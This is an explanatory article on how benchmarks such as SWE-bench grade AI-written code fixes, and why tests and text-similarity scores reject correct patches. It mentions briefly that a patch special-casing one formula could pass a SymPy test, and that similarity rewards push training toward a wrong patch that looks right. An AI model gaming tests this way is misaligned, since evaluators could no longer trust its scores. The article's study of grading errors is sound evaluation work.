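# Grading AI-written code fixes: how tests and text comparison reject correct patches, and what to do about it

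## What a passing or failing grade says about a patch

Software projects keep public records of bugs and the code changes that fixed them. Since 2023, AI researchers have turned these records into test problems for language models that write code. The AI system receives the project's source code from before the fix and a task description, usually the text of the bug report or feature request. It returns a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. A grading program then runs hidden tests and marks the patch as passing or failing. The share of tasks that a system passes is its resolve rate, the figure that AI companies quote when they release a coding model.

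*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for these benchmarks, with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, three people to each, and OpenAI dropped any task in which even one of the three saw a serious flaw. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the subset, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but much of the research on grading errors uses it. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 harder tasks in several programming languages, of which 731 are published. Its task descriptions include a list of requirements and, where the tests call particular functions, the names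 of those functions.

### One task from bug report to verdict

The SWE-bench task django-11099 is small enough to explain in full. It concerns two validators in Django, a Python framework for building websites, that decide which usernames a site will accept. Both checked names against the regular expression (a compact pattern for matching text) `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the name, the brackets list the permitted characters, and the `$` marks the end. In Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so the validators accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Grosse reported this in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and suggested the pattern `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, in which `\A` and `\Z` match only the very start and end of the text.

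The AI system gets that report as its task description, along with a snapshot of the repository (all the project's files) as it was when the human developer began work. It isn't shown any part of the developer's fix.

The reference patch is the human fix that Django merged. It changes two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z` in each validator, and leaves `^` alone because a developer had noted under the report that `^` and `\A` behave the same in this setting. So Grosse's proposed pattern and the merged one differ as text but accept exactly the same usernames.

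Jimenez and colleagues split each merged change in two. Edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the hidden tests, and the remaining edits became the reference patch. They ran the tests in the test files before and after applying the reference patch. Tests that failed before and passed after are the evaluation tests, which SWE-bench lists as FAIL_TO_PASS. Tests that passed both times are the regression tests, listed as PASS_TO_PASS, which check that a patch doesn't break something else.

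Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of Django's test file from a later release, shows roughly what such tests look like. One test checks that a validator rejects every name in a list, including "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The validator accepts that name with the old pattern, so the test fails until the new pattern replaces it. Another test, which checks the minimum length of passwords, passes with either pattern, as a regression test should.

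When a patch comes in, the grading program works through these steps:

1. It restores the repository to the snapshot and installs the project.
2. It adds the hidden tests.
3. It applies the patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the program tidies its formatting and tries once more.
4. It runs the tests and reads the status of each one from the log.
5. It marks the task as resolved only if every evaluation test and every regression test passed. A test missing from the log counts as a failure.

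A patch that fails even one test gets no credit. The median SWE-bench task has one evaluation test and 51 regression tests.

Some failing grades don't show that the code is wrong. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* separates "unresolved" tasks, where the tests ran and did not all pass, from "errors", where the run produced no result because the patch did not apply, the software environment did not start or time ran out. Those two totals include failures probably caused by infrastructure, so anyone judging a failed patch should open its log first. A corrected patch also needs a new run name, because the program stores results by run name and returns the old result if the name is reused. The research organisation Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by leaving out tasks that its staff could not validate on their own machines. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page covers 484 of the 500 tasks.

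### What the tests were for

The developers who wrote these tests had just fixed a bug, and they wanted to confirm the fix and catch any later change that broke it. They had no reason to consider whether a different solution would also pass. The process of building the benchmark does not check this either, since it establishes only that the tests fail without the reference patch and pass with it.

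To leave room for solutions unlike the human one, Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests, when run before the fix, crashed in a way that suggested they relied on names the fix had yet to introduce. Deng and colleagues went further and wrote the expected names into the task description. They still list as a limitation that real tasks "may have a variety of correct solutions", some of which the original tests reject.

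With the username bug the risk is small, because a test that tries out usernames checks only which ones are accepted, not how the pattern is written. If the developer had instead written a test that compared the pattern's text with `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, the reference patch would have passed, but a patch using the pattern from the original bug report would have failed, even though both patterns accept the same usernames.

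### Three claims inside the word "resolved"

The official guide defines a resolved task narrowly: the patch made the required tests pass. OpenAI, introducing the Verified subset, read more into the same event and wrote that passing the evaluation tests "means the edit solves the issue". Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, point out that the label "resolved" often blurs findings of quite different kinds. At least three claims hide in it:

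- The patch passes these tests.
- The patch behaves like the reference patch on every permitted input, which is to say that the two are functionally equivalent.
- The patch meets the requirement in the task description without breaking existing behaviour. This is what "correct" means from here on.

The grading program checks only whether a patch passes the tests. Passing doesn't prove equivalence, because tests try only a handful of inputs. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns a function in the algebra library SymPy that crashed on the formula `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the new line in its evaluation test checks that same formula. The reviewers rated the test as perfectly fair, and it is, because any real repair will pass it. But a patch that treated that one formula as a special case would also pass the new line.

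A patch can also be correct without being equivalent to the reference patch, which contains incidental choices that nobody asked for. If the reference patch contains mistakes, an equivalent patch will have them too.

Wu and colleagues reconstruct an audit called PatchDiff, which began with 877 patches that had already passed on SWE-bench Verified. When the auditors ran all of the developers' tests for each project, 68 of these patches failed. On newly generated inputs, 260 behaved differently from the human-written reference patch. The auditors examined 77 of those 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, so for about two-thirds of the patches they examined, a difference in behavior from the reference patch did not settle whether the patch was correct.

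A failing grade also shows only a limited amount. Because the reference patch passes the test, a failure means that the new patch differs from it in something the test checks, provided the test gives the same result every time. The difference might be a wrong answer or the wording of an error message. Jimenez and colleagues describe a case where the failure was deserved. Sphinx, a documentation generator, formatted one section wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model SWE-Llama edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, so the patch failed a test that generated documentation with the setting off. Anyone using Sphinx with that setting off would have run into the same mistake.

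### Four outcomes and two rates

Once someone has settled whether each patch is correct, a grade can turn out in four ways. The grader can accept a correct patch or reject an incorrect one, and in both cases it is right. A false rejection is a correct patch that it fails; many papers call this a false negative. A false acceptance is an incorrect patch that it passes. The following table sorts 100 invented patches, 60 of them correct:

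| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Incorrect | 10 (false acceptances) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

There are two sensible ways to measure how often this grader wrongly fails a patch. It rejected 6 of the 60 correct patches, a false-rejection rate of 10%. It rejected 36 patches in total, so about 17% of its rejections were mistaken. The second figure matters to someone who wants to know how many failed patches deserve a second look. Both figures have the same numerator, and they are easy to confuse in papers and blog posts.

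In real data, the share of correct patches that a filter rejects can be much higher than the share of its rejections that are mistaken. PATCH-SIM is an older filter that judges patches by how much they alter a program's execution. In a later reassessment that Wu and colleagues cite, it rejected 3 of 10 correct patches and 210 of 493 incorrect ones. Its false-rejection rate was 30%, on a very small sample, but only 3 of its 213 rejections (1.4%) were mistaken. Someone who looked only at the rejected patches would have thought the filter was much better at keeping correct patches than it was.

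The reason is that the makeup of the rejected pile depends on how many correct patches went in. Write *c* for the share of all patches that are correct, *r* for the false-rejection rate and *d* for the share of incorrect patches that the grader rejects. Then

share of rejections that are mistaken = *cr* / (*cr* + (1 − *c*)*d*).

In the invented example *r* is 10% and *d* is 75%. Holding those two fixed and giving the same grader 1,000 patches from weaker and stronger systems produces this:

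| Correct patches submitted | Correct and rejected | Incorrect and rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 675 | 1.5% |
| 600 | 60 | 300 | 16.7% |
| 900 | 90 | 75 | 54.5% |

The quality of the tests is the same in all three rows. A failing grade is almost always right for a weak system but wrong more often than not for a very strong one. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023 resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench, whereas OpenAI put the best score on the Verified subset at 80.9% in February 2026. The two task sets differ and neither score is a true share of correct patches, but the field has clearly moved down the table. It is harder to say how far, because *r* and *d* will not stay fixed in practice. A strong system's mistakes may be subtler, and its correct patches may solve problems differently from a weak system's.

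### Counting tasks and counting patches

Readers can also confuse percentages of tasks with percentages of patches. Someone auditing a benchmark for unfair tests counts tasks, while a false-rejection rate is a percentage of patches. The difference tends to be hard to see in a resolve rate, because each system usually submits one patch per task.

Suppose ten AI systems each submit one patch for each of 100 tasks, 1,000 patches in all, and 20 of the tasks (20%) have an over-strict test, one that requires something the task description does not specify. Suppose also that 600 of the patches are correct, that 100 of those are for the 20 faulty tasks, and that half of those 100 happen to meet the extra requirement. The grader then rejects the other 50, a false-rejection rate of about 8% (50 of 600). If the extra requirements had been impossible to guess, all 100 would have failed and the rate would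 have been about 17%, with the same 20 faulty tasks.

OpenAI reported in 2026 that 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited had material flaws. It had audited only problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The figure is the share of those problems that were flawed, not the share of correct patches that graders fail.

SWE-ABS is a project that adds stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues report that its creators inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 (10.6%) in which their new tests were tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. After they revised or removed those tests, the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed (19.8%). Neither percentage is a false-rejection rate, because the first counts tasks and the second combines bad patches that the old tests missed with any correct ones that the new tests rejected. To separate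 them, someone has to work out which patches were correct.

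## Grading by resemblance to the human fix

Some graders compare a patch's text with the reference patch instead of running it, and treat a close match as a sign that the patch is right. With Django's username bug, a grader that required identical text would fail a patch that used the equally good pattern Grosse suggested in the bug report.

### A small bug and four patches

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. The Python function `mean(xs)` adds up a list of numbers and divides by the length of the list, so on an empty list it divides by zero and crashes. The bug report asks only that it not crash. The reference patch adds one line, which returns 0.0 when the list is empty:

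```python
def mean(xs):
    if not xs: return 0.0
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Here are four other patches for the same bug:

```python
# Conditional expression
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0.0

# try/except
def mean(xs):
    try:
        return sum(xs) / len(xs)
    except ZeroDivisionError:
        return 0.0

# Returns None
def mean(xs):
    if not xs: return None
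    return sum(xs) / len(xs)

# Drops "not"
def mean(xs):
    if xs: return 0.0
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The conditional expression and the `try`/`except` return the same result as the reference on any list of numbers. The `None` patch returns Python's marker for a missing value when the list is empty. This is also correct because the report didn't specify a number, though a reviewer might prefer one. The patch that drops `not` is wrong because it returns 0.0 for every non-empty list and still crashes on an empty one.

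### How graders calculate the scores

Exact match is the simplest method. The grader passes a patch only if its text is identical to the human fix, sometimes ignoring differences in spacing. It rejects all four patches here, including three correct ones.

Other methods give partial credit. BLEU comes from machine translation, where researchers introduced it in 2002 to compare a program's translation with a human one. For code, it works on tokens, the smallest units of a program, such as a name, a bracket or the word `return`. The grader does the following:

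1. It splits both programs into tokens.
2. It takes every run of one, two, three and four tokens in the patched program and finds what share of each length also occurs in the reference. A run earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it.
3. It multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root.
4. If the patched program has *c* tokens and the reference has a larger number *r*, it multiplies the result by e^(1 − *r*/*c*), a penalty for being short.

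The function has 22 tokens with the reference patch and 21 with the wrong one. All 21 single tokens of the wrong version occur in the reference, as do 19 of its 20 pairs, 17 of its 19 triples and 15 of its 18 runs of four. The fourth root of the product of these four fractions is 0.917. Multiplying that by the length penalty, 0.953, gives 0.875, or 87.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, objected that BLEU treats code as if it were prose. They proposed a weighted average of four scores:

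CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weight + γ·Match_ast + δ·Match_df

- BLEU is the score just described.
- BLEU_weight looks at single tokens only and counts keywords such as `if` and `return` five times as heavily as other tokens.
- Match_ast compares syntax trees. A parser turns a program into a tree in which, for example, an `if` statement sits above its condition and its body. The grader removes the leaves, which hold things like variable names, and finds what share of the reference's subtrees also occur in the other program.
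- Match_df compares data flow. For each use of a variable, the grader records where the value came from, then finds what share of the reference's records the other program has as well.

Ren and colleagues began with equal weights of 0.25 and later recommended 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4.

Sequence similarity usually means the score from `SequenceMatcher`, a tool in Python's standard library. It finds the longest stretch that two sequences share, then searches again to its left and right. If the shared stretches contain *M* items and the two sequences contain *T* items in total, the score is 2*M*/*T*. All 21 tokens in the wrong patch appear in the same order in the reference, so it scores 42/43, or 0.977.

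This is how the four patches come out when the grader compares whole functions token by token and ignores indentation:

| Patch | BLEU | Keyword-weighted | Syntax tree | Data flow | CodeBLEU, equal weights | Sequence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops `not` (wrong) | 87.5 | 95.3 | 62.5 | 100 | 86.3 | 0.977 |
| Returns `None` | 87.3 | 89.1 | 100 | 100 | 94.1 | 0.955 |
| Conditional expression | 66.6 | 77.9 | 37.5 | 100 | 70.5 | 0.762 |
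| `try`/`except` | 65.7 | 72.1 | 62.5 | 75 | 68.8 | 0.756 |

The syntax-tree column uses a simplified tree in which the reference has eight nodes: the function, the `if`, the `not`, two `return` statements, the division and two function calls. A real parser would produce more nodes, so the percentages would differ somewhat.

The wrong patch outranks all three correct ones on BLEU and on sequence similarity. CodeBLEU ranks the `None` patch first but places the wrong patch well above the two that behave exactly like the reference. The recommended weights give the same order. So no cut-off on any of these three scores would accept the conditional expression and reject the wrong patch. Data flow doesn't help separate them either, because its records track only variables and `not` is an operator.

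The original, crashing function also scores well. Its sequence similarity to the human fix is 32/38, or 0.842, which is higher than that of the conditional expression or the `try`/`except`. Comparing only the edits avoids this problem but widens the gap between the wrong patch and the conditional expression. On the added lines alone, the wrong patch scores 0.91 and the conditional expression at most 0.30.

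The example is contrived, but Ren and colleagues found similar problems. They show a function for averaging an array that returns the wrong variable and still gets a BLEU of 95.47 and a syntax-tree match of 100, though their data-flow score catches the mistake. They also tested three systems that repaired bugs in Java functions. All three had BLEU scores above 90, but only 3% to 18% of their outputs matched the reference exactly, and human judges gave them average marks of 1.4 to 2.0 out of 5. The BLEU scores were probably high because a function with a small bug already shares most of its text with the repaired version.

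### What each kind of match guarantees

Exact text is one of four relations that a patch can have to the reference, and they form a chain:

same text → same syntax tree → functional equivalence → meets the requirement

Each relation implies the next one, provided that the reference itself is correct. None of the arrows runs backwards, as the `mean(xs)` patches show:

| Patch | Same text | Same tree | Equivalent | Meets the requirement |
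|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with `return 0.0` moved to its own line | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditional expression, `try`/`except` | no | no | yes | yes |
| Returns `None` | no | no | no | yes |
| Drops `not` | no | no | no | no |

The arrows hold only if each relation is defined strictly. "Same text" has to include the edit's location, since the same line can do different things inside and outside an `if` block. "Same tree" has to include names and constants. CodeBLEU compares trees that leave these out, which is why the function that returned the wrong variable scored 100.

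A grader that requires a stricter relation than the task does will reject some correct patches. Exact match is the strictest of the four relations, and a test that requires the reference's function names or wording causes a similar problem. A high similarity score guarantees none of the four relations.

### How often correct patches look different

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, measured how often correct patches differ from the developer's, using repair tools that predate large language models. They collected patches that ten tools had produced for Defects4J, a set of 395 real bugs from six Java projects, and kept those that the tools' creators had labelled correct. Students then rechecked nearly all of the labels, with three students checking each one. Of the 177 patches that remained, 132 were the same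 as the developer's and 45 (25.4%) were syntactically different.

Of the 45 patches, 33 edited the same place as the developer but in a different way, 10 made a different edit in a different place, and 2 made the developer's edit somewhere else. In one case, the developer had deleted a three-line `if` block. The tool SimFix kept the block but changed its condition to one that could never be true, which has the same effect. Of the 33 patches with a different edit in the same place, 21 involved conditions, much like the variants of `mean(xs)`.

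Wu and colleagues cite the study as a challenge to exact textual matching as a rule for correctness, and it is a strong one. On this sample, exact match would have rejected at least 25% of the correct patches. It would also have put the tool ACS ahead of JAID on a leaderboard. JAID produced 25 of the correct patches and ACS produced 17, but only 14 of JAID's were the same as the developer's, compared with 16 of ACS's.

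The 25% is not a reliable estimate for today's coding models. Wang and colleagues counted a patch as correct only if it was equivalent to the developer's, which excluded patches like the one that returns `None`. Including such patches would raise the share that look different. The fixes were also small. The developer had changed 2.3 lines on average where the tool's patch was identical, and 5.7 where both the place and the edit differed. Larger fixes probably leave more room for variation, and many SWE-bench tasks need larger fixes than these.

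The students also found two patches that made the developer's edit in the wrong place. The developer had put the change inside a conditional branch, but the tool CapGen put it outside, which altered the program's flow. Those two patches are not among the 177. A grader that compared only the added lines, and not their position, would have accepted both.

### Text similarity in older tools and in training

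Text comparison was a common way to grade repair systems that learned from examples. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of security fixes, gives several cases. VulRepair, a 2022 tool for repairing security flaws, was graded by exact matches with the developer's fix, and the later systems NAVRepair and LLM4CVE were graded with CodeBLEU. *PATCHEVAL* objects that such scores measure resemblance rather than correctness, since a patch can look very much like the real fix and still leave the software open to attack.

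Text similarity has since found a second use, as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce attempts like the better-rewarded ones. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, a project at Meta, trained a version of the Llama 3 model on bug fixes from GitHub with this reward:

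- −1 if the model's answer is in the wrong format
- otherwise, the `SequenceMatcher` similarity between the model's patch and the reference patch, from 0 to 1

They chose this method because running tests for so many projects would have been expensive and most of the projects had no environment ready to run. Training produced about 819,000 attempts to score, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems in each of 1,600 steps.

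The training method rewards each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the four `mean(xs)` patches in the table above were one such group. Their average sequence similarity is 0.86. Training would push the model towards the two patches above that average, the wrong patch and the `None` patch, and away from the two below it, which are equivalent to the reference. The researchers concede that their reward may keep the model "from exploring alternative, functional equivalent solutions".

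Even so, the model improved. It resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which grades patches with tests rather than text comparison. Part of the gain came from learning to produce well-formed edits, which the original Llama model did only 12% of the time. Formatting doesn't explain all of it, though. When each model was given the right files and one try, the new model repaired 34.8% of the bugs, while a comparison model trained to imitate worked examples repaired 29.6%, despite slightly better formatting. A model can apparently still learn from a noisy reward if the reward is right often enough, but grading a single patch fairly requires much more accuracy.

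Wei and colleagues also tried exact match as the reward for SWE-RL, giving 1 for an identical patch and 0 for anything else. The average reward was still close to zero when training ended, because the model almost never reproduced the developer's text. They attributed this to the variety of real patches. The model trained this way was worse at repairing bugs than the one trained on partial similarity.

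Later projects got mixed results from text rewards. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), a string-matching reward reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning. A reward from a separate model trained to score patches improved performance significantly but led to more syntax errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a language model's judgment of whether two patches mean the same thing worked better than text similarity. Text similarity was unreliable below 0.5, while the model's judgment remained useful even for patches that looked quite different. This fits the `mean(xs)` example, where the conditional expression scores at most 0.30 on its added lines. However, distrusting scores below 0.5 would not catch the wrong patch, which scores 0.91.

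### Where text matching is good enough

The best argument for comparing text is that it takes less setup than running tests. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* that tests need a test suite and a working environment for every project, while text similarity needs only the reference patch and one quick calculation. They also note that text similarity fails every valid solution that looks different from the reference patch.

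*PATCHEVAL* shows how much work a runnable environment can take. Wei and colleagues collected 1,000 security flaws and spent at most two hours trying to reproduce each one. Public demonstrations of the attack existed for 442 flaws, and the team got 192 of them to work. They built demonstrations from scratch for 38 of the other 558. That left 770 flaws, more than three-quarters, without a test to run. For those, they could only compare a patch with the developer's fix, either by matching text or by asking a language model.

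A patch that makes the same edit in the same place as a correct reference is also correct, and a grader can accept it without running it. A mismatch gives almost no information about whether a patch is correct, so the grader can send all other patches to tests, a comparison of behaviour or a human reviewer. Exact matches are less reliable when the score is meant to measure skill, because a model that memorised the reference patch during training will match it too.

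A mismatch is more informative when there is practically only one way to write the fix. In the Java bug-repair experiment by Ren and colleagues, exact match correlated more closely with human scores than CodeBLEU did (0.999 against 0.979). They attribute this to the bugs being small, the right output usually being unique and the judges scoring with that output in mind. The evidence is thin, since each correlation was calculated from three systems and the judges saw only 50 problems. On the task of writing a new function from a description, which allows more varied answers, exact match had the lowest correlation of the three measures, at 0.912.

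Text matching also depends on a reference that contains only the fix. Developers often merge a fix together with unrelated changes, such as reorganised code or new documentation, and a patch that leaves those out will look less like the reference even if its repair is identical. For *PATCHEVAL*, four security researchers cut each of the 1,000 fixes down to the lines that removed the flaw. A second team of eight then reviewed the results and revised 103 of them.

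## Why a test suite fails a correct fix

Running tests avoids many of the problems with comparing text, but some correct patches still fail. A test may require something that the task description leaves open or even contradicts. Sometimes the test run itself breaks for reasons unrelated to the patch. Such faults are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The log of a failed run usually contains a clue to the cause.

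### Narrow tests

A narrow test accepts only one way of implementing behaviour that the task description asked for. OpenAI's clearest example is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes and comes with a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the optional notes that give a value's type. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to include `a : String`.

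The developer who fixed this added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. The task description doesn't mention the name. A patch that reads type hints inside one of pyreverse's existing functions can draw the right diagram, but its log will contain this error:

```
ImportError: cannot import name 'get_annotation' from 'pylint.pyreverse.utils'
```

The import is at the top of the test file, so Python cannot load the file and runs none of its tests. The log therefore doesn't show whether the diagrams are correct. One missing name can make many tests fail this way. In a task from the Python library attrs, *SWE-Factory* (2025) found that the tests depended on something only the reference patch supplied. With that patch, all 21 tests ran and passed. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out tasks that rely on new names, but they evidently missed pylint-4551.

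Other narrow tests require a message to have exact wording. In scikit-learn-14520, which OpenAI describes, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that `TfidfVectorizer` accepted an argument called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. One reasonable fix is to make the argument work. The test instead requires a deprecation warning, a notice that a later version will drop a feature, and its text must begin "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". The developers settled on that text in a discussion that the AI system is never given. A patch that makes `copy` work will fail, as will one that issues a deprecation warning in different words. Both failures appear in the log as a missing expected warning.

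The mismatch is easier to spot when the log prints both messages. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) gives the example of astropy-13033, from an astronomy library. The reporter wanted an exception that told users which required columns were missing from a table. The test compares the whole message, including the phrase "expected ['time', 'a'] as the first columns but found ['time', 'b']". If the patch's message in the log also names the missing column, the patch did what the reporter wanted.

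A test can also require an arbitrary value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes one such case, django-16667. Django's date-selection widget crashed when a request contained a very large year, month or day, and the reporter wanted the crash to stop. The test requires the widget to return "0-0-0", a sentinel value that stands for "no valid date". For other invalid dates, the widget already returned whatever the user had submitted. A patch that does the same for huge numbers stops the crash but fails the test, and the log shows an assertion comparing the submitted numbers with "0-0-0".

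The last example comes from walinuxagent, a program that manages Linux machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The command `waagent -help` left the `-show-configuration` option out of its help text. The reference patch added the option and also changed `usage()` to return the help text instead of printing it. The only evaluation test searches the returned text for the option. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a patch by a language model that added the option to the printed text. The model ran the command and confirmed that the option appeared, but the patch failed. A Python function that only prints returns `None`, so the log for such a patch should show a `TypeError` from searching inside `None`.

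### A text comparison inside a test

All of these tests run the code, but some in effect check the patch's text. A test that imports `get_annotation` can pass only if the patch contains that exact name, and a test that compares a whole message can pass only if one string in the patch matches exactly. This is the same error as exact-match grading, applied to a few words instead of the whole patch. It is harder to notice because the log shows an ordinary test failure, as if the grader had measured behaviour.

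A test can also reject a correct fix because of the type of an internal value. In django-11790, which Aggarwal and Hu also examined, the username box on Django's login form had lost its `maxlength` attribute, which tells the browser how many characters to allow. The test requires the value that the form stores in Python to be the integer 255. Several AI-written patches stored the text `'255'` instead, as Django's own `CharField` does. Both values produce `maxlength="255"` in the web page, so nobody using the form could tell the patches apart.

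Demands like these multiply. Suppose that a test fixes *m* details that the description leaves open, and that a correct patch happens to match detail *i* with probability *pᵢ*. If the choices are independent, the share of correct patches that pass is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₘ*.

If a test suite checks three details that correct patches match 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, only 4.5% of correct patches pass. One detail that nobody would guess brings the pass rate close to zero, however reasonable the others are. For example, the tests for django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. A model can get that name only by a lucky guess or by remembering Django's later release notes.

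### Wide tests

A wide test checks behaviour that the task description doesn't specify. This often happens because developers deal with several problems in one merged change, while the benchmark's task description comes from a single bug report.

SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the description of sympy-18199, the function misses the root *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, 0 is a root when *a* = 17², *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, because 0⁵ and 17² both leave remainder 0. The merged change fixed this and two other reported problems, and made the function work when *p* is not prime. The tests cover all of these changes. OpenAI found that models often added the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

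The input on the failing line of the log shows whether the rejection is fair. If *a* is a multiple of a prime *p* and zero is missing from the answer, the patch should fail. If *p* is composite, the test is checking behavior that the description doesn't mention. A reviewer can confirm this by looking up the merged change on GitHub, where the developer listed all three bug reports. In a similar Sphinx task, sphinx-10614, the merged change closed three reports, but the AI system receives only one of them.

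In django-13794 the extra requirement is closer to the original request. Django's `add` filter, which joins two pieces of text in a page template, returned an empty string when one piece was "lazy", meaning that Django would work out the text only when needed. The reference patch made lazy objects in general support the `+` operator, and one evaluation test adds two lazy integers. A patch that converts the lazy text to ordinary text inside the filter will pass the filter's tests but fail that one, with a `TypeError` about `+` in a test that never uses the filter. This test could also be called narrow, since it effectively determines where the repair has to go, but it matters more that the reporter asked only about the filter.

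In extreme cases, the tests and the description concern different bugs. Wang, Xu and He found an example in DVC, a tool for managing versions of data, where someone had accidentally linked the merged change to report 4796 when it fixed report 4504. A patch for the bug in the description can't be expected to pass tests written for the other bug.

### Tests and descriptions that conflict

Some tests require behaviour that is plainly wrong. Flipt, a program that switches software features on or off for chosen users, has a rule operator called `isnotoneof` that should return true when a value is absent from a list. The developer who added it mistakenly made it behave exactly like its opposite, `isoneof`. The project later corrected this, but a SWE-Bench Pro task still uses the tests from the original change. One of them looks for the value 3 in the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and expects `isnotoneof`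 to return false. Since 3 isn't in the list, a working operator returns true and fails the test, so a patch can pass only by reproducing the bug. The log shows only that the test expected false and got true, so the reviewer has to work out the right answer by hand.

In pylint-4661, the test requires a different directory from the one in the bug report. A user asked Pylint to stop keeping its data in `~/.pylint.d` and to follow the XDG specification, a convention for where Linux programs store their files. The user gave `~/.local/share/` as the right location, but the reference patch used the system's cache directory, and the test accepts only that. According to Aggarwal and Hu, none of the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified passed the task. When a patch follows the bug report, the log shows two file paths, one of which appears in the report.

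A description can also lead the solver to a fix that the tests reject. In django-12308, Django's administration pages displayed JSON data as a Python dictionary. The reporter suggested calling an existing function, `prepare_value`. This works for all valid JSON, but one part of the evaluation tests uses a dictionary with a tuple as its key, which JSON cannot store, and requires the page to display it in Python notation. A patch that follows the suggestion raises a `TypeError` there.

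Other descriptions mislead because they omit later discussion. Developers often ask for details or change the agreed behaviour in the comments below a bug report, but a SWE-bench system receives only the original text. In sympy-20916, a maintainer (one of the people who run the project) asked for more information, and the reporter replied with code that contained a key part of the problem. Wang, Xu and He also found tasks in which the maintainers had replaced the behaviour that the report asked for, so a system that follows the report implements the wrong behaviour. In the log, this looks like an ordinary wrong answer, so the reviewer has to read the comments to find the cause.

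### What a competent engineer could infer

Defenders of these benchmarks can fairly reply, for many tests, that real bug reports always leave things out and that a good engineer fills the gaps from the surrounding code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a request that `PolyFit`, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn, should cope with missing data in *x* and *y*. One AI-written patch raised an error when the two had different numbers of missing values. The original test didn't catch this because it removed values from both at once. Nobody specified what should happen when only *x* has a gap, but hardly any reader would take the request to allow an error there, so a test for that case would be fair.

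Aggarwal and Hu offer a scale that helps to locate the limit. The examples in the right-hand column are mostly theirs:

| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour in the description, or its own example | The report gives an input that crashes, and the test uses that input |
| 2 | What a careful reader would infer, such as related inputs or an existing pattern in the code | `round_half(2.5)` gives 2.0 instead of 3.0, and the test also tries −2.5 |
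| 3 | Visible behaviour, but only one valid choice among several | The report asks for a clear error, and the test requires exact wording |
| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | The test calls a private function or looks for a new name |

Aggarwal and Hu treat a detail as settled if the description states it or leaves only one reasonable choice. A test is over-strict if a reviewer can describe a reasonable, correct fix that would fail it, even if most developers would have made the same choice as the original developer. The two authors don't count contrived fixes or fixes that handle only the literal example in the bug report.

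That last rule also catches some tests that do little harm. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks where the tests required a detail such as a particular list order or error text, yet nearly every leading system passed. Someone deciding whether to keep these tasks might reasonably leave them alone. But the high pass rate doesn't justify rejecting a patch that failed because it made a different choice.

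An appeal to convention supports a test only if the reference patch followed that convention, and some reference patches did not. Django's date widget already returned the submitted values for other invalid dates, Django's `CharField` already stored its maximum length as text, and the help function in walinuxagent already printed its output. An engineer who followed existing practice would have failed the tests in all three cases.

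The test file that imports `get_annotation` also imports a function named `get_visibility`, so an engineer might well guess a name that starts with `get_`. But nothing in the code determines the rest of the name, or whether the fix needs a new function at all. OpenAI concedes that some models might intuit the name.

Wang, Xu and He instead count a vague description as incomplete only if a maintainer asked the reporter for the missing part. They reason that a model can't be expected to understand what a project's own expert could not. This criterion is more objective than a reviewer's opinion, but it probably misses some incomplete descriptions, because a maintainer who already has a fix in mind doesn't need to ask which error message the reporter wants.

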